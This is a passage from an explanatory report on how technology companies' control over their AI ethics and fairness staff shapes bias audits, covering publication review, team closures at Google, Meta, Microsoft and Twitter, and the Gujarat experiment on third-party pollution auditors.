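The same thing can happen without any choice by managers. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff often depended on the goodwill of product teams, and that the teams who cooperated tended to include people who already cared about fairness. Those teams' products may well be less biased than the ones ethics staff could not examine. One interviewee's colleagues could not get a test connection that matched what customers used, so they could audit the product properly only by writing programs to scrape data from it, as outside auditors do. Their experience qualifies the 2022 survey, in which no in-house auditor reported lacking access.

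Some product teams never think of consulting their company's ethics staff. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that such problems "rarely surface" because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

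An employer can close a line of research, as Facebook managers reportedly did with a study of racial bias on Instagram, which the company owns. According to NBC News' *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say*, the company's researchers began studying proposed rules for the software that disables accounts for bullying and other offences in mid-2019. They found that under the new rules, American users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users whose activity suggested they were white. The employees said managers then told them to stop studying racial bias in the system and not to share the result with colleagues, according to The Hill's *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*. Instagram adopted a slightly different version of the rules. Business Insider's *Black Instagram users were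 50% more likely than white users* (2020) says the company reportedly blocked staff from checking that version for racial bias.

Facebook replied that the researchers had used a flawed method, and Alex Schultz, its vice president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored research. The criticism may have been fair, because the researchers had inferred race from behaviour, and a gap in removal rates doesn't show how many removals were mistakes. If 15 in every 1,000 Black users and 10 in every 1,000 white users lost their accounts, somebody would still have to check a sample of removals from each group against the rules to estimate the error rates. But these flaws were a reason to run a better study, and according to the employees, the company refused to allow one.

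When a company restricts a finding among its own staff, it also keeps it from the auditors it hires. Facebook hired civil rights auditors in 2018 to examine racial issues on its platform. In a Washington Post report republished by the website IBW21, the auditors said Facebook had not told them the details of its internal research on how its algorithms affected minorities.

An employer can also restrict how staff describe their research. Woo's *Google Strips DEI Language From Some Internal Research Studies* (The Information, 2025) reported that Google employees had told colleagues who do user research on the company's devices to remove language about diversity, equity and inclusion from their work or lock the work down. Deleting a phrase from an introduction need not change a study's results, but a researcher who can't describe a study as a comparison of Black and white users may find it easier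 not to make the comparison. Locking a report can also keep its findings from the team that designs the next device.

Google also removed the focus on equity from an AI team's mission statement, according to Digital Watch's *Google revises AI team's mission statement, removing equity focus*. A spokesperson quoted by the news site DIGIT explained the company's wider changes to its diversity policies by saying that Google, as a federal contractor, was evaluating what recent court decisions and executive orders required. That statement concerned the workplace and the company's annual report, not research on its products.

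### When staff join a project

Several people told Ali and colleagues that product teams often consulted them after training a model and shortly before launching it. An auditor who has a week instead of a month might test sex and race separately rather than make an intersectional comparison. Her report would be accurate but could miss a gap between groups defined by both sex and race.

A late start also affects the remedies an auditor proposes. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had largely given up recommending that teams collect new data, because most teams thought about responsible AI only at the very end, and concentrated instead on repairs that were still possible. An executive who read only the resulting recommendations could conclude that the product had needed only small repairs.

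Product staff have little time for fairness work either. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), an interview study of people who build recommendation systems at large technology companies, every participant spent 10% or less of their time on fairness. That is at most four hours in a 40-hour week, including any time spent answering an auditor's questions.

### Whether their advice binds

*The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of long-running fairness programmes, asked its interviewees whether fairness staff act as "guides, gates, or partners". A gate can stop a launch, while a guide can only advise. Most of the staff in Ahlawat and colleagues' study were guides. A scientist whose team joined a major project three months before its launch recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

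Auditors who lack authority can change their findings because they expect resistance. Some interviewees narrowed their requests to product teams for this reason. An auditor who finds three faults and believes the team will repair only one may press that one and mention the others briefly, to keep the team's goodwill for the next project. Others change their wording. One researcher told Ali and colleagues that she rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This may get a fault repaired, but the company will then record discrimination as a quality problem.

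Several of the staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed thought that product managers should make the final decision, rather than have more authority themselves, because product managers also have to consider cost and usefulness. This argument has some merit, since an auditor held accountable only for harm has little reason to care whether a useful product is released. Participants in a workshop run by Rakova and colleagues took the opposite view and recommended a veto that nobody could overrule. A few companies have moved in that direction. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described an early assessment that sends any "sensitive use" of AI to a committee for approval.

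Lawyers already have this kind of power. One interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer says a regulation requires something, no executive's disagreement will matter. Participants in *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* likewise said they communicated clearly and productively with legal teams but had trouble doing so with fairness teams. Ethics staff therefore present their concerns as legal risks when they can, which puts concerns without a law behind them at a disadvantage. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a project addressed no legal risk and would seriously hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it started. In the United States, the federal retreat from disparate-impact rules may therefore have weakened in-house auditors as well as regulators.

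### Who approves publication

Companies that employ researchers commonly read their papers before publication. In December 2020, the month Gebru left Google, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that the company had added a further review for "sensitive topics". Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race or gender. These subjects also included bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), which carried the same story. The policy therefore affected which studies researchers began as well as which ones they published.

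In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers writing a paper on recommendation software to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from "the real challenges". According to an extract from the story that Hasnain posted on a personal website, their draft had raised concerns that such software could promote "discriminatory or otherwise unfair results". The published paper used different wording. Comparing a draft with the final text provides better evidence than an interviewee's general impression, but it doesn't establish whether the authors agreed with the change.

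Google declined to comment on the story. The reporters, Dave and Dastin, quoted an internal web page where the company reasoned that apparently harmless projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

An employer's pre-publication review can greatly change which findings are published while rejecting very few papers. Suppose a company's researchers complete 40 studies of its products, and 20 find serious bias. The researchers expect a long argument over those 20 and never submit ten of them. The reviewers then approve all 20 favourable papers and five of the ten unfavourable ones. Readers see 25 papers, of which five report serious bias, so the share falls from a half to a fifth even though every published figure is accurate. Anyone who checked the reviewers' records would find only five rejections, because the other ten papers were never submitted.

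### Managers, promotions and contracts

An auditor's findings often reach executives through her manager. If that manager is also responsible for launching the product, he or she may summarize "fails for Black women" as "performance varies between groups." The second phrase is true, but it gives executives less reason to delay the launch.

A team outside the product division avoids this problem but may learn less. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics teams within product or engineering groups could anticipate developments and plan for them. In 2026 Google announced that its 90-person AI responsibility team would move from DeepMind, its AI laboratory, to its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team would lose access and independence as a result.

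Reporting lines can also change too often for anyone to finish an investigation. An intern who worked on responsible AI at a large company told Ali and colleagues that his team had three different bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned, which made it harder to avoid repeating their projects.

Promotion criteria give staff a reason to choose some problems over others. A member of one responsible AI team told Rakova and colleagues that many of the team's volunteers had trouble fitting their work for it into their performance evaluations. In the study by Ahlawat and colleagues, staff found it hard to justify projects that served small groups of users, because leaders judged a project by how many people it affected. Some worried that such a project would hurt their own evaluations. This is a serious problem for bias audits in particular, because an auditor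 whose promotion depends on the number of users she helps has a reason to neglect minorities.

The usual measures of performance can hide a model's poor results for a minority of its users. A model that is right for 97% of a majority making up nine-tenths of its users, and for 77% of the remaining tenth, is 95% accurate overall, so an engineer whose target is 95% has met it. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 of 26 interviewees used standard performance measures in place of fairness measures, and 11 reported having no fairness techniques in place. The interviewees were general AI researchers and engineers, so their answers describe the people auditors have to persuade.

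Contracts limit what staff can say about any of this. The employees who told NBC News about the Instagram study asked for anonymity because they were not authorised to talk to the press. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that employees at Google DeepMind in London were growing frustrated with legally binding restrictions on their speech. An auditor who can't discuss her results outside the company can't ask an independent statistician whether her method is sound. If her managers then call it flawed, as Facebook's did, nobody else can settle the dispute.

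One man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to have to become a whistleblower if a serious fault appeared around a launch, and he saw nothing in place to protect him. Several interviewees said that staff from marginalised groups felt this pressure most, because they were more likely to feel they had to speak up.

### What interviews with volunteers can't show

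Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or their company's legal advice. The people under the tightest restrictions are therefore probably missing, which would make employers look more permissive than they are. On the other hand, people with a grievance may be keener to talk than satisfied staff, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

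The samples are also small and similar. The three main studies cover 77 interviews, mostly with people based in the United States, and all three recruited partly through referrals, so participants may have recommended friends who shared their opinions. Ahlawat and colleagues excluded legal and policy staff, who might have given a different account of why a company rejected a recommendation, and the three studies include almost no accounts from the product managers involved.

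Even with a perfect sample, interviews could not show how often employer influence changes a finding, because an auditor may not know why her manager dropped a project and can't observe what she would have written in a different job. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare similar audits under different reporting lines or publication rules. Only two of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used a controlled experiment of any kind. Few of the studies covered generative AI, so older findings may not describe the companies that now matter most. The reviewers call for research inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

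Deng and colleagues describe a study by Vaast, who interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and the same 26 in 2023. The practitioners perceived a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. A change in the sample can't explain that result because Vaast interviewed the same people both times. However, their perception that ethics had become more important isn't evidence that anyone gained authority.

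### Legitimate reasons for review and secrecy

Employers have good reasons for some control over what their audit staff publish. A paper about a hiring tool could expose applicants' records, identify a customer or show people how to cheat the tool. Reviewers may also catch a mistake, and a company can fairly object if its own staff publish a false accusation against its product.

These reasons justify only some changes. Removing a customer's name protects their privacy without changing the error rates, but a more positive tone protects nobody's privacy. Legal risk is harder to judge, because a company may sensibly want to withhold an accurate finding that could help someone sue it, while the person with a claim has an equally good reason to want it published. A review can therefore serve the company's legitimate interests and still keep information about bias from the public.

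Some employers have allowed unwelcome results to appear. Twitter published its staff's finding that its image cropping favoured white people and women. Company employees also helped write the interview studies, which criticise how technology companies treat responsible AI. Rakova's co-authors included employees of Accenture and Spotify, one of Ali's worked at Google, and five of the 2026 review's nine authors work at Microsoft. This suggests that companies do not suppress all such criticism.

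However, the interview studies did not attach their criticisms to named companies. A paper about the industry's habits is less risky for an employer than one about its own named product, such as Twitter's study. Published papers also cannot show what share of unwelcome findings becomes public, because outsiders don't know how many a company's staff have made.

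## What happened to the ethics teams that companies cut or reorganised?

An employer that controls what its ethics staff publish can also dismiss them or dissolve their team. Google parted with both leaders of its best-known AI ethics group between December 2020 and February 2021. Meta, Twitter and Microsoft then closed ethics teams in 2022 and 2023. All of these companies except Twitter said the work would continue, usually inside the groups that build their products, but outsiders have had little means of checking this.

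### Google's Ethical AI team

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led the Ethical AI team in Google's research division. According to *Google Overhauls Ethical AI Team*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, the team built tools to make models more transparent, examined how ideas about race show up in AI, and published a framework for finding a model's risks during development. Megan Kacholia oversaw the team under Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI.

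In late 2020 Gebru was about to publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper she had written with Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others. It criticised large language models, including Google's BERT, partly because they learn from text scraped from the web and can repeat the prejudices in it. Google executives told her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions for staying at the company. Her managers took this as an ultimatum and told her they had accepted her resignation, but Gebru says she never offered to resign and that Google fired her by email.

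The two accounts disagree about who ended the job but agree about the demand that came first, which matters more for judging in-house research. Dean told staff that the paper had ignored relevant work. An academic journal's reviewers, who don't employ the author, might have made the same objection, but they would have asked for a revision.

More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked Mitchell out of its network while it investigated an allegation that she had copied documents about Gebru's departure to a personal computer. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, on 18 February the company put Ethical AI and several other fairness teams under Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering who had been working on site reliability. Croak would report to Dean, and Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers. Google dismissed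 Mitchell the next day. Dean apologised to staff that week for how the company had handled Gebru's exit.

In a video announcing her appointment, Croak said there was a lot of conflict in the field and that she wanted people to discuss it "in a more diplomatic way, perhaps". That is a reasonable thing for a manager to want, but staff who had just seen their two leaders go could also have heard it as advice to be more diplomatic themselves.

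Google reported in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that after "a prominent researcher left", it made its review of research papers more consistent and transparent, appointed personnel specialists to review certain sensitive departures, and more than doubled the team that works on keeping employees. It also brought "dozens" of research and technical teams into one organisation to coordinate their work better.

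Some staff on Google's AI ethics team saw less change than the company reported. Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) quotes Alex Hanna, a former senior researcher on the team, who called the review of papers "arbitrary" and said a paper's reception depended heavily on who reviewed it. Hanna and the engineer Dylan Baker had left in February 2022 for DAIR, Gebru's institute. Google declined to tell Tech Brew whether it had changed the review process, although its own report had already announced a change.

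In May 2021 Croak said that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. The same article reported that a year later the company would not say how many people it had added. Hanna said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said the teams were still growing. Google's progress report describes the organisation as "growing to 200 experts" and, in the same sentence, as a consolidation of existing teams. Hanna and Croak could therefore both be right, since the organisation could have grown by absorbing existing teams without Google employing more ethics researchers.

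Croak's organisation continued to do research, and she reviewed its previous year's work on responsible AI in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023). But it had little power over products. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in the organisation, told Tech Brew that Google's other divisions were "in no way, shape, or form" required to get ethics reviews from it. He still thought Google was heading in the right direction, and said some teams, such as YouTube's, did ask for reviews. Google put Lemoine on paid leave that week. Baker was less hopeful: "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could."

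### Meta's Responsible Innovation team

Margaret Stewart, a vice president at Facebook, set up the Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to help product groups find and deal with possible harms to society before releasing products. It had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists, and consulted academics, users and outside privacy experts. Its remit was wider than bias. Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*, notes that Stewart published a blog post explaining why she was optimistic about the team only a year before Meta closed it.

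Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The company had recently reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff in July to expect smaller teams. Meta said it remained committed to the team's aims and would reassign most of its members, but it did not guarantee everyone a new job. In March 2023 Meta said that most of them were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*).

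Neither report includes a former team member's version of events, so the only public account of where the work went is Meta's. The phrase "still at the company" also doesn't specify what people now do. An ethics researcher who moves to a product team might spend her time reviewing its plans for harm, or she might do ordinary design work on a deadline.

### Twitter's machine-learning ethics team

Twitter's team, which published the image-cropping study, examined whether the site's algorithms treated people fairly. Elon Musk disbanded it in 2022, less than a week after taking over the company as chief executive and days before the first round of layoffs, which removed thousands of other employees.

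Former employees told Wired that they had been doing "important new research on political bias", which could have helped social media companies avoid unfairly penalising particular viewpoints. According to Bove's summary of that report, the team knew what Musk intended and hurried to publish months of work in the weeks before he took over. This is the only one of the five cases in which staff are known to have hurried to publish findings before their employer acted.

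Twitter gave no explanation, and it soon had no active press office. It also did not claim that other staff would take over the work. Twitter is therefore the clearest case of lost bias research, but it is a poor guide to the other companies, because a new owner firing thousands of people within days is different from management reassigning 20 people.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's principles and rules, and its Ethics and Society team helped product designers apply them. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, a former employee said that colleagues would read the office's principles and not see how to apply them. The employee said the team showed them how, and made rules where none existed. The team's last work included looking for risks in Microsoft's plan to put OpenAI's models into its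 products.

An ethics team in Microsoft's AI organisation once had 30 members. A reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to seven, and by March 2023 Microsoft had closed it as part of layoffs affecting about 10,000 people, roughly 5% of its workforce. Bove reports that the company moved the original members to product teams or laid them off.

Microsoft gave a consistent explanation throughout. In October the executive in charge of AI told the remaining members that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that more of the work was moving into individual product teams. In March a spokesperson said that over six years the company had increased the number of product staff dedicated to its AI principles, and that it had also enlarged the Office of Responsible AI, which reviews sensitive uses (Meyer, 2023, *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*). Microsoft told Bove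 that "hundreds" of employees across the company worked on AI ethics.

Current and former staff thought the closure left Microsoft with no dedicated team to tie its principles closely to product design, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, which reproduces the opening of the original report by the newsletter Platformer. Their worry about timing is supported by a recording Platformer obtained, in which the executive John Montgomery told workers that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were applying "very, very high" pressure to get the newest AI models to customers quickly.

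Meyer also asked Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, whether the remaining arrangements would last. Bryson had visited Microsoft some years earlier and believed its commitment was sincere, since ethical principles had reached many parts of the company. But she thought this was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre. A product group can keep applying the rules it has learned for quite a while, so the effects of losing the central team might appear only when a new kind of product arrives and nobody has the job of working out which rules it needs.

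### Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta also had a Responsible AI unit, separate from Responsible Innovation. Its director, Esteban Arcaute, described its purpose as the responsible design and operation of AI systems. In 2022 Meta decentralised the unit and moved its members closer to product groups, and in 2023 it laid some of them off. Arcaute told Fortune in March 2023 that responsible AI "continues to be a priority at Meta". The company split up the rest of the unit that November.

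When Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, some of the staff moved to the group building generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Those in the generative AI group are at least near products that people use, but it is harder to see how a fairness specialist would continue her work in infrastructure.

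Meta did not answer TechTarget's questions, so the possible explanations come from outside analysts. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested that the team may not have contributed enough to revenue, or that Meta expected new laws soon and wanted compliance staff more than internal advice on ethics. Kashyap Kompella, who runs an analyst firm, saw logic in moving ethics staff closer to engineers, because each side would better understand the other's aims and constraints. But he advises his clients to also keep a separate layer of oversight for risk, law and compliance. His advice supports moving the staff, but not removing separate oversight, if that is what Meta did.

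### Google's later moves

Google did not close its remaining teams. It moved them repeatedly, and press reports often give different teams almost the same name.

One of these teams was Responsible Innovation, which was never part of the Ethical AI team. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 with half a dozen full-time staff to check projects against Google's AI Principles, a set of public commitments that included avoiding unfair bias. By 2022 it included ProFair, short for "product fairness", a group that tested AI products for weaknesses and biases. This made Responsible Innovation closer to a team of in-house bias auditors than any of the others. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports as a milestone that the company expanded Responsible Innovation that year and moved it into the Office of Compliance and Integrity, in the global affairs division, for "more centralized governance"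 of all Google's products.

Gennai left suddenly in January 2024 and Google split the team. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that 90% of its members went to the trust and safety team, which is also in global affairs. The rest stayed where they were, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*. The team of only about 30 people had reviewed more than 500 projects in the previous year, including the chatbot Bard. Google said the change put responsible AI at the centre of its trust and safety work. Employees weren't sure how the reviews would now happen, or whether the company could still keep its promise to develop AI responsibly. Most product teams had never been required to ask for the team's guidance.

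In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research, the division that included Croak's organisation, would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He added that other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety, a central office where Google was investing more in testing.

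The latest move came in August 2026, when Google decided to transfer about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that also runs lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes it as part of a wider reorganisation due in early September. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter summary of a Wall Street Journal report, includes Google's statement that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. It also reports that staff told managers the move would weaken their independence and narrow their view of what the teams behind Gemini, Google's main AI model, were building. Some had asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

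| Date | Who moved | Destination | Google's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Ethical AI and other fairness teams | One organisation under Croak | Better coordination |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Compliance office, global affairs | More centralised governance |
| January 2024 | 90% of Responsible Innovation | Trust and safety, global affairs | Puts responsible AI at the centre of trust and safety |
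| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams in Google Research | DeepMind | Closer to where models are built |
| August 2026 | About 90 DeepMind staff | Global affairs | Closer to other responsibility teams |

The evidence doesn't establish that the last two rows describe one team joining DeepMind and later leaving it. The 2024 group consisted of the research division's responsible AI teams, which had worked on fairness and the social effects of AI. Shopifreaks describes the 2026 group as testing whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studying how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Some people may have belonged to both, since the 2024 arrivals had more than two years to change jobs within DeepMind, but no account of the 2026 move traces the unit back to them. The 2026 group is also not the Responsible Innovation team, most of which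 had already moved to trust and safety.

The reasons can be compared even if the teams differ. Closeness to engineers and closeness to other reviewers are both useful, but a company may have to give up some of one to get the other. Google chose closeness to engineers for its research teams in 2024 and closeness to other reviewers for the 90 people in 2026. Its case would be stronger if it had explained what changed in between. One change was in DeepMind's management. On 5 August 2026, the laboratory's co-founder Demis Hassabis handed its day-to-day running to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*). Dean, who had overseen Gebru's team, left Google to start another company. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), employees wondered whether power was shifting from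 DeepMind's London office to Google's Californian headquarters. The transfer of the 90 staff fits that interpretation, but it would also fit a routine reorganisation under a new manager.

The move also has mixed effects on independence. If a reviewer in DeepMind thinks a new model should wait a month, her objection goes to the executive who wants to release it. In global affairs, it goes to an executive with no launch to protect, which is an improvement. But that executive may be trying to persuade a government that the company's models need no new rules, so a written finding of harm would be awkward for him too. Whether the reviewer gains or loses independence depends on which executive has more to fear from her report, and in either case she can see less of the model after the move. Neither of the team's reported tasks is a bias audit, so the case is evidence about Google's control of its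 reviewers but offers little evidence about how much bias testing the company now does.

### Layoffs, headlines and the missing denominator

Four of the closures, counting Meta's two teams separately, came while technology companies were laying off staff of all kinds. The companies cut more than 300,000 people between the start of 2022 and March 2023, according to Bove. That month, Amazon laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its streaming service. The Financial Times reported that Google had also cut an unspecified number of responsible AI jobs, but a Google spokesperson called this inaccurate.

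In a bad year, companies would have closed some ethics teams even if no executive had anything against them. Newspapers make the pattern of closures look stronger than it is, because they report when an ethics team closes but not when one carries on. Suppose 60 companies each have an ethics team and an events team, and six of each close in a bad year. Readers will see six stories about ethics teams and none about events teams, and may conclude that companies singled out their critics.

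General layoffs don't explain everything. Twenty-three of the 30 people in Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had gone by October 2022, three months before the company announced that it would cut 10,000 jobs. The exits of Gebru and Mitchell had nothing to do with saving money. Google's later moves were transfers, and so were two recent changes at OpenAI, neither of which concerned bias. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company broke up a group created in 2024 to promote its stated mission of benefiting humanity and moved its seven employees to other teams. Then in July 2026, according to the Financial Times, it closed Preparedness, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies disbanding that team but, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains, does not dispute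 that senior staff in separate teams are now responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

The Next Web also gives the best argument for such changes, which is that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten. Its members write assessments while other people build the models, whereas a specialist who works beside the engineers can stop a mistake on the day they make it. Interviews by Ali, Christin and colleagues lend this some support, because ethics staff outside the product groups complained of joining projects too late.

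Finding out whether companies cut ethics staff harder than other staff requires comparing the share of ethics jobs lost with the share of all jobs lost. At Microsoft, the result depends heavily on who counts as ethics staff. Suppose the company laid off all seven remaining members of Ethics and Society, and that its "hundreds" of other people working on AI ethics numbered 300. Then it lost 7 of 307, or about 2%, which is less than the 5% cut across the company. Now suppose each of the 300 spent a tenth of their time on ethics, the most that anyone reported spending on fairness in the interviews with builders of recommendation systems. They would then count as 30 full-time staff, and the company would have lost 7 of 37, or 19%. Microsoft has not published the figures that would show which estimate is closer.

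### Testing the claim that the work continues

Headcount is the simplest part of the companies' claim to test, provided that they count hours as well as people. Google says in its 2022 report that its Principles Pioneers, volunteers who look for fairness and human rights problems in AI products, grew from 75 to 423 in about a year. They can spend up to a fifth of their working time on the programme. That would equal about 85 full-time staff if everyone used the whole allowance, but only about 21 if they averaged two hours in a 40-hour week. A company that has spread its ethics team among product groups could publish the number of people and hours for the year before the change and for each year since.

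An outside researcher could begin to test the claim of redistribution without the companies' permission. Many former members of these teams list their jobs on professional networking sites, so the researcher could count how many of Microsoft's 30 were still doing ethics work at the company after one year and after three. If 25 were, the claim would look much stronger. This method would miss people with no public profile, and the researcher would have to take job titles at face value.

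A team's authority is harder to measure, and its place in the company is a poor guide to it. Google's central Responsible Innovation team reviewed hundreds of projects, but most product groups could choose whether to submit theirs. A committee inside one product division, Google Cloud, could turn business away. According to Google's 2021 report, the committee decided in 2019 against a product for assessing creditworthiness because it could disadvantage people by sex or race, and confirmed the decision in 2020. A second committee, of four senior executives who all had to agree, then declined many custom projects of the same kind. Google Cloud eventually stopped developing such systems until it could reduce the risk.

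This is the best evidence for the companies' claim, because these reviewers worked within the group that would have earned the money. Google also chose the example itself. The second committee may have had power because of its members' rank, which a fairness specialist doesn't gain by joining a product team. Moving a specialist into the team whose product she reviews lowers her from grade 1 towards grade 0, which is self-review, on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of control over auditors.

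For outsiders to measure reviewers' authority, a company would need to release a log of its reviews, giving the date of each one, the fault found, the change requested, whether the product team made it, and who overruled the reviewer if it didn't. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) says the company's AI launches "undergo expert reviews" to confirm that they meet its standards, which could be true even if the reviewers had never stopped a launch. The log could leave out customers' names and technical secrets and still be useful. If reviewers had demanded changes to a fifth of projects before a reorganisation and a fiftieth afterwards, that might mean they had lost authority, although better-designed products could also cause such a fall.

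Google reported publishing more than 500 papers on responsible innovation between 2018 and 2021, about 15% of its total of more than 3,300. Yearly figures for that share would show whether the research shrank after each reorganisation, but not whether the papers had become less critical of Google. The company's 2022 report also describes unwelcome results from internal tests of Imagen, a product under development that makes pictures from written descriptions. It favoured people with lighter skin and matched jobs to Western gender stereotypes, and Google decided not to release it at that point. A steady supply of such cases from product groups would be good evidence that spreading the work among them had not suppressed critical findings.

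Reuel and colleagues found that Meta's bias reporting declined after Llama 2, the language model it released in July 2023. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team four months after that release, which may have contributed to the decline. But reporting by Google and Anthropic declined too, which suggests a shared cause, such as competition or politics. The specialists may also have continued testing while Meta stopped publishing the results.

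A stronger test would compare products within one company. When Meta or Microsoft sent specialists to some product groups and not others, it created something close to an experiment. An outside auditor could measure the gaps between sexes and races in each product before the transfer and a year later, to see whether they shrank more where the specialists went. The company would have to disclose when and where it moved the specialists and let the auditor test older versions of the products. It would also have to explain how it chose the groups, because if it sent specialists to the products with the worst problems, those products might still look worse a year later even if the specialists had helped.

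## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

A company can also pay a separate firm to audit its products. The firm's staff don't rely on the company for promotion, but the firm wants repeat business, and a client who dislikes its report can hire another auditor next year. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this incentive changes the results of bias audits. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers could check the auditors' figures by sending someone else to repeat the measurements.

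### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The High Court, which set up the scheme, included some safeguards. An audit firm could work at one factory for only three consecutive years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, but the factory still chose and paid the auditor.

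Regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues that the scheme's audit reports were unreliable (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

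The experiment covered 473 factories in two industrial regions and lasted two years. The researchers assigned about half of the factories at random to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of a fee from the factory.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, known as back-checks.
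- In the second year the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks were over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. If factories had been cutting their pollution just enough to pass, the back-checks would have clustered there too.

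Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system lowered that figure by 23 percentage points, to about 5%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems. Compared with their own reports under the old system, these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one, so honest firms volunteering for the new system can't explain the change.

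About six months after the last audits, emissions from factories under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a fall of 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for the worst offenders, so other factories had less reason to fear an accurate report.

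The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If a central fund pays but the factory still chooses, auditors can compete by being lenient. If the regulator chooses but the fee is too low, the auditor can't afford to take the measurements. If the fee is generous but nobody checks the work, she can invent the readings and keep the extra money. The evidence on individual parts is weaker. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, but every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at once, so this comparison was not randomized. Duflo and colleagues also found tentative evidence that back-checks had an effect of their own, because audit firms reported more accurately on factories under the old system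 if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

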